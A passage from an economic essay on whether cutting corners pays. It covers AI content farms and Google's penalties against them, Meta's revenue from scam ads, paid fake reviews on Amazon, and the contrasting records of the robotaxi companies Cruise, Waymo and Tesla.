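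The pages got few visits, even when they ranked well. The 2,000 articles received 782 clicks in the first two and a half months and 1,381 in sixteen months, or about 0.7 per article. If a thousand visits earn $10 from advertising, the articles would have earned about $14 in total, while generating them at $2.25 each would have cost $4,500. The exploiter would have lost money however long Google took to react. On the same advertising assumption, Causal's articles would have earned $20 each.

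### Why the practice spreads while sites fail

The number of AI content farms has grown anyway. DoubleVerify counted more than five times as many AI "slop" sites (sites full of low-quality AI-generated pages) in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and traffic to them was four times as high, according to Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*. These figures imply that average traffic per site fell by at least a fifth. Monthly requests for advertisements on such pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. DoubleVerify sells protection against these sites, and part of the increase could come from better detection.

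Graphite, an SEO firm, ran a detector on a random sample of 65,000 web articles of every kind, published between January 2020 and May 2025. AI-written articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, and the two stayed about equal after that, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*. Yet only 14% of the articles ranking in Google were AI-written, as were 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, so the true share in Google was probably nearer 10%. The AI share may be lower in Google than among new articles partly because pages from before ChatGPT can still rank. Many AI-written articles are also not slop. Still, farms seem to have been far more successful at publishing articles than at getting people to read them.

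Turnover partly explains why content farms persist. The number of sites online at any moment is roughly the number that start each month multiplied by the average number of months they last. If Google halves how long sites last but ten times as many start each month, five times as many will be online.

An operator can also make money when most of its sites fail. A site with 100 articles at $2.25 each and a $10 domain costs $235. Suppose most sites attract nobody, like SE Ranking's, but an occasional one gets as many visits per article as Ward claimed for Causal. At $10 per thousand visits, that site brings in $2,000, so the operator makes money if one site in eight succeeds. If writing costs $15 per article instead, each site costs $1,510, and about three in four would have to succeed. The prices and the size of a success are rough guesses, and Causal was a real company, not an anonymous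 new domain.

Running many sites also reduces the effect of a penalty. Google's definition of scaled content abuse includes spreading pages across several sites to hide their number, but a group with 200 sites loses only half a percent of them when Google demotes one. Spammers replaced a domain after it was blocked, whereas a content farm can already have the replacements running.

The companies in Ray's sample had a different reason. They were mostly ordinary businesses, in fields such as travel, cybersecurity and healthcare, that had bought a service from a vendor. The vendor is paid whether or not the traffic lasts. Most of the declines came after the vendor had published its success story. Many of these stories are still online, although the articles they praise are gone, so new customers can read about the rise in traffic without learning that it later fell.

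Finally, Google's search rankings are no longer the only target. Flynn and Fischer describe brands and publishers competing to influence what chatbots recommend, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so a page that Google demotes may also appear less often in their answers, but not necessarily.

### Who gained and who was displaced

Demand Media itself does not seem to have profited. It lost about $60 million between 2009 and 2013 and made money only in 2012. Those figures include its large domain-name business, so they don't show how much it made or lost on cheap articles. The clearest winners were the shareholders who sold in the IPO. They kept the $86 million, less fees, and the investors who bought their shares bore the loss.

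Nobody has published the accounts of an AI content farm. DoubleVerify's *DV Exclusive* (2026) says that such a network generates significant revenue if advertisers fill even a fraction of its ad space. But if advertisers had filled all 834 million ad requests that DoubleVerify counted in September, at $2 per thousand, the whole group of sites would have earned only about $1.7 million that month. DoubleVerify presumably sees only part of the market, so the real figure could be several times higher, but the money is spread over thousands of sites.

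The content farms have probably kept whatever they earned, because the penalties Rijo lists cut off future traffic and advertising but don't reclaim past income. They did not always keep their market position, since the sites in Ray's study often ended up with less search traffic than before they began.

There is better evidence that rivals copied content farms than that farms drove rivals out. Yahoo paid $100 million for a competing farm, Associated Content, a few months before Demand Media went public, as AdExchanger recalled in *Demand Media Co-Founder Rosenblatt Is Out As CEO*. Yahoo then did little with it. More recently, the businesses in Ray's sample adopted a farm's methods even though they had real products. Careful publishers may well have lost income too. DoubleVerify argues that every advertising dollar spent on slop is diverted from a publisher that pays for journalism, but it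 has not measured the loss, and diverting $1.7 million a month would not be enough to close many newspapers. There is also no figure for how many readers Exceljet lost to Causal's copies of its topics.

### Honest publishers caught in the updates

Google's corrections helped some careful publishers. In April 2011 Google said that many great publishers had been getting more traffic since the first Panda update. But later corrections did the most lasting harm in this history, and that harm fell on people who were not running content farms.

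In September 2023 Google released its Helpful Content Update, aimed at pages that seemed to exist for search engines instead of readers. In March 2024 it released its longest core ranking update so far, intended to reduce unhelpful and unoriginal content by 45%. Ray reports significant losses for many small publishers. Some had written original articles but followed SEO advice so closely that their pages resembled a content farm's. Many of the sites hit in 2023 had not recovered by May 2026, despite enormous efforts by their owners. Ray worked with many of these owners but gives no count, so the scale of the damage is unknown.

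Some errors of this kind are hard to avoid. Google's scaled content abuse policy depends on why somebody published a page, but software can only examine the page and how people respond to it. If Google sets its filter to catch more farms, it will usually catch more honest sites that look like them.

The two kinds of mistake also differ greatly in cost. A farm that loses a site loses perhaps $235 and can start another the same day. An honest publisher who earns $30,000 a year from one site, and can't rebuild its reputation elsewhere, loses future income worth $300,000 today at a discount rate of 10%.

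Mistaken penalties also weaken the incentive to be careful. The basic condition for exploitation to pay, e/c > 1 + λ/r, assumes that careful income is safe forever. Suppose instead that a careful site faces its own yearly risk, μ, of a permanent and mistaken demotion. Its income is then worth only c/(r + μ), and exploitation pays when

e/c > (r + λ)/(r + μ).

At a discount rate of 10%, a content farm that expects to last one year before Google penalizes it has to earn 11 times as much per year as an honest site to be worth the same, assuming Google never penalizes honest sites by mistake. If Google wrongly penalizes an honest site once every ten years on average, the farm has to earn only 5.5 times as much.

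## Scam advertising on Meta and fake reviews on Amazon

Banks closed spammers' merchant accounts because card networks could fine the banks, and Google demoted content farms because useless results annoy the people who search. A platform that sells advertising or takes a commission may have less reason to act against fraudsters, because they pay it too. The evidence is unusually good for two such platforms, Meta and Amazon. Documents leaked from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, contain its staff's estimates of what it earned from scams. Economists tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were buying five-star reviews.

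### Why a platform may tolerate fraud

Scammers pay the platform for advertisements just as honest advertisers do. If the platform auctions the space, their bids can also push up the price that honest advertisers pay. Victims will mostly blame the scammer. Someone who clicks on an investment ad on Facebook, joins a WhatsApp group and loses money two months later may not remember that it began with an ad. Even a victim who does blame the platform may stay, because leaving Facebook means losing touch with the people on it. Honest advertisers who dislike the scams also find it hard to leave, because they have to advertise where the users are.

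Klein and Leffler's argument for honesty depends on customers being able to trace the harm and leave, and here many can do neither. A platform still has a reason to limit fraud, because people who have lost money to one ad may stop clicking on any of them, which lowers the value of the advertising. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) similarly argue that fake reviews may bring Amazon extra sales in the short run but erode the trust that makes reviews useful.

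A platform that cares only about profit will increase its spending on fraud enforcement until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in lost trust and fines. It won't count victims' losses unless a court or regulator makes it pay for them.

### $16 billion from scams and banned goods

Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) drew on internal documents from 2021 to 2025. In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. This category is broader than fraud because it includes illegal casinos and banned medical products. Staff also estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and earned about $7 billion a year from them. That is roughly $1.30 per thousand ads shown.

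Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion. In November 2024 they noted that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, and that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. Regulators would have to fine Meta $1 billion seven times a year to offset that income.

However, this comparison overstates what Meta gained. If it had banned the scammers, other advertisers would have bought much of the same space, probably for less. Meta's extra income from tolerating scams is only the difference between what the scammers paid and what those other advertisers would have paid.

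### How Meta treated suspected scammers

Meta's systems estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and Meta banned only those rated at least 95% certain. If the estimates were accurate, nine out of ten advertisers rated at 90% were frauds, and all ten could keep advertising. This threshold makes sense if wrongly banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as keeping 19 fraudulent ones. That may be roughly true for Meta, which loses years of revenue when it bans an honest advertiser, but it is much less plausible once the victims' losses are included.

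Meta did not block a small advertiser until it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, and some of the biggest spenders kept advertising after more than 500 strikes.

From 2024, Meta charged more to likely scammers who fell below the threshold, a policy it called "penalty bids". In an invented example, an honest advertiser bids $5 for a thousand views and the penalty is 50%, so a suspected scammer has to pay over $7.50 to win. A scammer who expects to make $6 from those views drops out. One who expects to make $10 still buys them, and Meta earns more than the honest advertiser would have paid. The policy may therefore have a weakness, because the scams most likely to survive it are the ones that take the most from their victims.

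In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million. The limit covered revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. At the time, Meta was trying to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, then to 6% in 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The planned cut of 2.8 percentage points by the end of 2025 is almost 19 times the limit, so Meta must have expected other advertisers to replace most of the income, or other teams to make most of the cut.

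### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Reuters published further investigations in December 2025, all available on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. One is about China, whose government blocks Facebook but lets Chinese companies advertise on it to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these companies rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

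In the second half of 2024 a special team reduced that share to 9%. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, after what an internal document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). It later disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies. By the middle of 2025 banned ads were back at about 16% of Meta's revenue from China.

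This is the closest thing to an experiment in the Meta documents. It suggests Meta could halve the problem within six months when it tried. The ten percentage points were worth about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue. A team under the 0.15% limit could not have made that cut unless other advertisers had replaced most of the money.

Meta also gave large Chinese agencies special protection. When its software flagged one of their ads, the ad kept running until a person had checked it, which could take days. Staff noted that the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives". In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly under this protection. They decided against punishing the agencies because "the revenue impact is too high". They proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads, but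 expected the advertisers to move to other accounts and the revenue to return.

To test how hard it was to get such an account, Horwitz told three agencies that he wanted to run banned ads, and each set him up with one for $30 or less. His ads, which offered a return of 10% a week, reached more than 20,000 people in a week. Meta's software suggested ten AI-generated variants, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Banning an account does little to stop a scammer who can replace it for $30, just as blocking a domain does little to stop a spammer who can register another.

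### Meta's reply

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta later found the true figure to be lower, but he declined to provide it. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that the company said only that fraud made up less than 10% of revenue.

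Stone said that Meta had produced the estimate to justify planned spending on enforcement, and had gone ahead with it. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% worldwide in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. According to Stone, the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and Meta did not have a policy of acting only when forced. He said that the penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall.

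On China, Stone told Horwitz and Tham that the special team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order it disbanded. Stone said Zuckerberg instead told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before users saw them, according to Stone.

The complaint about the 10.1% estimate is plausible, but the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the comparison with a $1 billion fine. Revenue fell after Meta introduced penalty bids, which is evidence against the suspicion that it introduced them to make money.

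The 58% fall is harder to interpret, because people report fewer scams both when they see fewer and when they think reporting is pointless. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. Removal counts are ambiguous too, because a platform can remove more ads by enforcing its rules better or by attracting more scams. Platformer compared Meta's 134 million removals with the 415 million scam ads that Google removed in 2024, and took the gap as a sign that Meta was doing worse. Meta's own staff made a more direct comparison in April 2025, when they reviewed forums where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google.

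### What checking identities would cost

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify the identity of every advertiser, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's staff thought they could do the same in any country within six weeks and that it would reduce scams. According to Horwitz, they estimated that it would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of Meta's total revenue, which came from advertisers it would have to block. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss is up to $7.9 billion a year. This figure is probably a better guide than the $16 billion to what Meta gained by being lax, although some of the advertisers it would lose are honest.

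Meta cancelled a plan to announce universal advertiser verification in 2025. It decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, and wrote a playbook for delaying such laws. Japanese regulators were upset about a flood of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, including investment schemes and fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta's staff learned which words people in Japan used to find such ads in its public ad library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up, aiming to make them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the verification rule that Meta had feared. Stone replied that the deletions were not misleading, because they removed the ads from the platforms as well as from the library. The deletions did remove those ads, but officials who relied on the searches would still have underestimated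 how many scams were left.

Taiwan was more successful. In 2024 its regulators demanded that large platforms verify all advertisers, and Meta's staff understood that each unverified scam ad would bring a fine of $180,000. At $1.30 per thousand views, an ad would need about 140 million views to earn that much, or six for every person in Taiwan. The staff calculated that the fines for disobeying would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, making it cheaper to leave, and Meta complied.

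Taiwan's digital ministry says investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonations by 94%. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29% in the places that required it. The ministry's figures cover only two kinds of scam. Taiwan had also begun scanning ads with its own AI system and collecting reports from the public, so verification probably caused only part of the drop.

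The rule also moved some of the harm abroad, as Meta's staff noted. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an ad in Taiwan, its system showed the ad more often in other countries. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue that way.

### Lawsuits, a European finding and steady revenue

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, citing the Reuters reporting. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued in April 2026, and Santa Clara County in California sued in May. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams on 22 October 2026. The state alleges in its complaint that a banned advertiser can return as soon as it provides a new email address or phone number. It is seeking penalties, refunds for consumers, a monitor, and the return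 of Meta's profits from the ads. The last demand could matter most, because fines so far have been small compared with those profits.

Many of these cases may depend on Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation argues that the law does not give Meta "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). The protection is weaker for material that a website helps to create, which is probably why several plaintiffs emphasise Meta's own advertising tools. Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers. Three users who say they fell for cryptocurrency scams make a similar claim (Kitson, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, 2026). In September Meta asked a court to dismiss one of the scam-ad suits, arguing that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task"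 of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

The largest threat comes from the European Union. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It counted millions of these ads and billions of views in the EU, and found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers, and to make scams easier to report. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million ads and removed 16 million accounts in the past year (*EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, ABC News,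 2026).

Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion. That is far more than the $1 billion that Meta's staff expected, or Taiwan's 2025 fines of about $590,000. But the staff also feared that universal verification would cost Meta 4.8% of its revenue, and at that rate the loss would equal the maximum fine in 15 months. A single maximum fine might therefore not make verification the cheaper choice, unless Meta expected another one.

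There is little sign that advertisers left Meta, whose revenue rose from $164.5 billion in 2024 to more than $200 billion in 2025. But Reuters published its first article in November 2025, so this growth is almost no evidence of how advertisers reacted to the article. The number of users who left because of scams is unknown.

### How Amazon sellers bought five-star reviews

Facebook also hosted a market for fake reviews used to defraud Amazon customers. In 2020, He and colleagues found about 23 private Facebook groups a day in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Each group averaged 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day. Many people belonged to several groups, so adding up these figures would overstate the size of the market. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

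A recruit bought the product at full price, waited about ten days, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. About 15% of the products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "verified purchase".

Research assistants joined these groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and picked posts roughly at random. Sellers avoided posting direct links, so the assistants used the keywords and photographs in each post to find the product on Amazon. The researchers counted each campaign as running from the seller's first post to the last, and tracked the product's reviews and sales rank. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, but the average was 23 days. Few of the products were new or badly rated. The typical product had been on sale for five months and had 45 reviews and 4.5 stars, although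 earlier campaigns may have inflated that rating.

Fake reviews can be cheap, and at a given price they are most profitable for sellers who spend the least on making the product. If a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller about $19, which covers making the product, Amazon's 8% commission, sales tax and PayPal's fee. A genuine sale earns the seller $8, so the review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, a genuine sale earns only $3 and the review has to bring in about eight extra sales.

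### A few good weeks

After a fake-review campaign began, a product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then returned to its earlier level within two to four weeks. The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, but that estimate includes purchases by the paid reviewers. The product also moved up in Amazon's search results and kept most of that gain for at least two months after the campaign ended.

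Sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so fake reviews might not have caused the increase in sales. In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, which helped to separate the effects. Sellers of 74 of the products happened to have started their campaigns around then, and these products gained hardly any reviews. He et al. compared them with similar products whose campaigns had started at other times. On Amazon's sales ranking, where a lower number means more sales, the 74 products' number rose by 22% while the others' fell by 16%. The people recruited to review the 74 products had presumably bought them too, so the difference probably reflects real customers who responded to the reviews. The main weakness of the comparison is the small number of affected products.

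Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products that had recruited reviewers. Most of the deleted reviews had five stars, which suggests that Amazon was good at recognising fakes. But half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared, and the average delay was over 100 days, by which time most campaigns had ended. Sherry He and colleagues saw Amazon ban few sellers and demote no products in search results. They suggest that demoting products when their fake reviews are deleted could make buying fake reviews unprofitable. It is unclear whether Amazon was too lenient or was weighing its commission on the extra sales against its reputation.

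Once the fake review campaigns stopped, sales fell and average ratings dropped below their level when the campaigns began. The share of one-star reviews rose, and among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days it passed 20% within two months. Customers often wrote that the product had stopped working or was a waste of money. These results are evidence against the argument, made earlier by some economists, that fake reviews might be harmless because good sellers would gain most from attracting customers who would then be satisfied. Some of the rise in the one-star share occurred simply because paid five-star reviews were no longer being added. That would not push average ratings below their starting level, though, unless the starting level was already inflated.

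Complaints can sharply reduce a seller's sales. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) found that an eBay seller's sales grew by about 5% a week before the first negative feedback and shrank by about 8% a week after it. At that rate, sales would halve in about eight weeks. Later negative comments came faster but did much less damage. The first comment may not have caused the whole decline, since a seller who is losing interest may both disappoint customers and list fewer items. Sellers also received more negative feedback than usual just before they left eBay, which would fit some of them no longer making an effort once they had little future business to lose.

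Sellers can offset some of this punishment by buying fake reviews. If a product averages 4.5 stars, it takes seven five-star reviews to cancel out a one-star review. Buying seven reviews for the $25 product that costs $15 to make would cost the seller about $136.

### Weeks for the seller, years for the platform

Amazon sellers who bought fake reviews benefited for about a month in their ratings and for two or three months in their search position. Meta has benefited from scam ads for at least four years. Its staff were already describing a "lack of investment" in detecting scams in 2022, and the benefit had not ended by December 2026. Disappointed Amazon customers leave complaints on the product's page, where the next buyer will see them, but someone who loses money through a Facebook ad has no comparable way to warn the next person who sees it.

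Meta very probably profited from scam ads. The fines Reuters reported are tiny compared with the billions a year Meta expected to lose by verifying advertisers, although the European case and the American lawsuits could still change that. It is less certain that Amazon sellers profited from fake reviews, because nobody has seen their accounts. The reviews probably made money for sellers with high margins but may well have lost money for those with low margins.

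Careful competitors seem to have fared better in advertising than on Amazon. Google remained the world's largest seller of advertising even though it kept verifying advertisers and Meta did not. Meta's staff worried that Google's example was leading regulators to expect more of other companies. On Amazon, the thousands of requests for fake reviews each day suggest that many sellers had copied the practice. Honest sellers presumably lost sales when these rivals moved above them in the search results, but He and colleagues did not measure how much.

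Meta and the Amazon sellers who used fake reviews kept most of what they had gained. Amazon deleted reviews but rarely banned the sellers, who kept their better search positions for a while after their ratings had fallen. Meta still has the advertising income and would lose much of it only if a court granted a demand like Rhode Island's.

A bad humidifier is a small loss that the buyer can often return, but money lost to a scam is much harder to recover. The FBI seized $214 million from promoters who had used Facebook and Instagram ads to find victims for a stock fraud, so some of those victims may be repaid. In Canada, scammers took over an air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to defraud her military colleagues. Police traced C$65,000 of the stolen money to bank accounts in Nigeria but had no power to seize it, so those victims have no similar prospect of repayment.

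## Robotaxis: Cruise, Waymo and Tesla

A car crash is easier to trace to its source than an online scam, because the car usually stays at the scene. California also requires a government permit for driverless taxis, or robotaxis, so an agency can stop them immediately. In 2023 Cruise and Waymo offered similar driverless rides in San Francisco under permits from the same agencies. Cruise lost its permits that October, and its owner stopped funding its robotaxis about fourteen months later. Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Tesla sold ordinary drivers a system called "Full Self-Driving" that they had to supervise constantly, and for years the name had few consequences for the company.

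### Cruise's expansion in San Francisco

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016 and planned for it to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise was the first company to charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco and had 4,000 employees at one point. Cruise began carrying passengers without a driver in September 2021 and began charging them in June 2022.

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless trips anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before allowing more expansion, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV),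 which issues a separate permit for driverless cars, then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, InsideEVs reported.

It is hard to say whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Of the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, 50 involved Cruise cars and 89 involved Waymo cars (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). But the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise, because only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Cruise's conduct after a crash is better evidence that it was the less careful company.

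### Twenty-two days in October

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. Cruise's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. It could have gone as far as 100 feet, according to the blogger Dan Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise and GM. The car stopped early because one wheel was spinning against her leg and the system registered a fault.

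By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road, and chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West said no. Cruise had already issued a press statement blaming the Nissan's driver. Vogt and his communications chief decided not to correct it.

Cruise also met several regulators that day. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the car moving again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Quinn Emanuel, in a more favourable account that Cruise published, found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video in its meetings, but that internet problems probably disrupted playback in three of them. Cruise's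 staff had planned to let the "video speak for itself" and did not describe the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that they had intended to mislead anyone.

Quinn Emanuel was not a disinterested investigator. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that both Cruise and GM were its clients, and that its report left out GM's internal discussions (Smith (2024)). Cruise later admitted that on the afternoon after the crash it had sent the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, a written report that omitted the dragging, which was worse than a bad internet connection. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The office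 also noted that Cruise had given NHTSA the full video the same day. Cruise therefore probably didn't plan to hide the dragging permanently, though it also left the dragging out of a second report ten days after the crash.

Cruise would have had difficulty hiding the dragging for long. Firefighters had freed the woman from under the car, and San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the full video the next afternoon and asked about the dragging. Forbes reported it on 6 October. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

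Cruise was able to rely on an incomplete account for those 22 days. If its exploitative strategy was instead to expand before its cars were ready, that strategy lasted longer, about sixteen months from its first paid ride.

### What the suspension cost

The fines were small. Cruise paid $500,000 to settle the criminal charge and $112,500 to the utilities commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and $1.5 million to NHTSA, according to The Verge's *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*. The total, about $2.1 million, equals about eleven hours of GM's 2024 spending on Cruise, which IoT World Today reported as $1.7 billion for the year.

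Losing the permits was far more expensive. The basic condition for exploitation to pay compares two incomes, but Cruise had very little income. KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reports that in eight years under GM, Cruise took in less than $500 million and had more than $10 billion in operating losses. GM was paying for a share of a future market, and the suspension delayed Cruise's entry while most of the spending continued. Cruise also paused its operations in other states, cut about a quarter of its workforce and lost its chief executive.

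On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It did not mention the crash. The suspension had clearly weakened Cruise's competitive position, but GM might have stopped funding the robotaxis without it. Ford had closed its own driverless-car venture, Argo AI, two years earlier because it thought profits were still years away, and Argo had no comparable scandal.

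GM kept Cruise's software and many of its engineers, and moved them to Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system for private cars. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, expected about $2 billion a year from Super Cruise within five years. By leaving robotaxis for driver assistance, GM shifted responsibility for the driving from itself to its customers.

### Waymo's slower start

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and did not open its driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. It started in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it was giving 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that it gave 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000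 a week. Its cars carried no passengers for nearly half their miles, so more rides do not necessarily mean a profit.

The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* gives the best independent evidence on Waymo's safety. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Other drivers also ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, according to the abstract, which is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis cause crashes by braking unexpectedly.

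Waymo itself calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, close to the 81% in the IIHS study. By its count, that is 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that about 185 happened. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Deaths are harder to compare because, at the US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only three or four fatal crashes over that distance. Quartz (2026) notes another limit, that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance.

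Waymo has had failures too. Its first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses, and the Austin school district found that this continued after an initial fix. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA itself on the day of the crash. Waymo is careful only by comparison, but it published its mileage, so outsiders could check its safety in a way they could not check Cruise's.

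Waymo's funding also made it easier for the company to be patient. Its parent, Alphabet, also owns Google. By the end of 2025, Waymo was seeking over $15 billion more at a valuation near $100 billion, according to a caption in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). It raised $16 billion in February 2026, which would last more than nine years at Cruise's 2024 rate of spending. A careful start-up without such backing could have run out of money before any rival lost its permit.

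### Nine years of "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla began selling an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" in October 2016. Buyers got a Level 2 system on the scale engineers use to grade driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 2, a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means they can drive without human supervision under certain conditions. Tesla first charged $3,000 for the option, on top of another driver-assistance package, and as much as $15,000 in 2022. It added "Supervised" to the name in 2024.

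The courts were slow to act. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury assigned the rest of the blame to the driver, who was using Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, and reaching for his dropped phone. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

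California's DMV began a case over Tesla's marketing in 2022. In December 2025 an administrative judge found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV instead gave the company time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the agency said that Tesla had complied, so no suspension took effect.

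Tesla has consistently argued that it told drivers to stay attentive and that they were responsible for the car. It said the driver in the Florida case was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car could have prevented the crash. It also argued that the DMV had known about the two names for years without objecting, and that no customer had complained in the California case. The argument about the accelerator has some force, and the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The lack of complaints is weaker evidence, because people who trust a system too much don't know it until something goes wrong.

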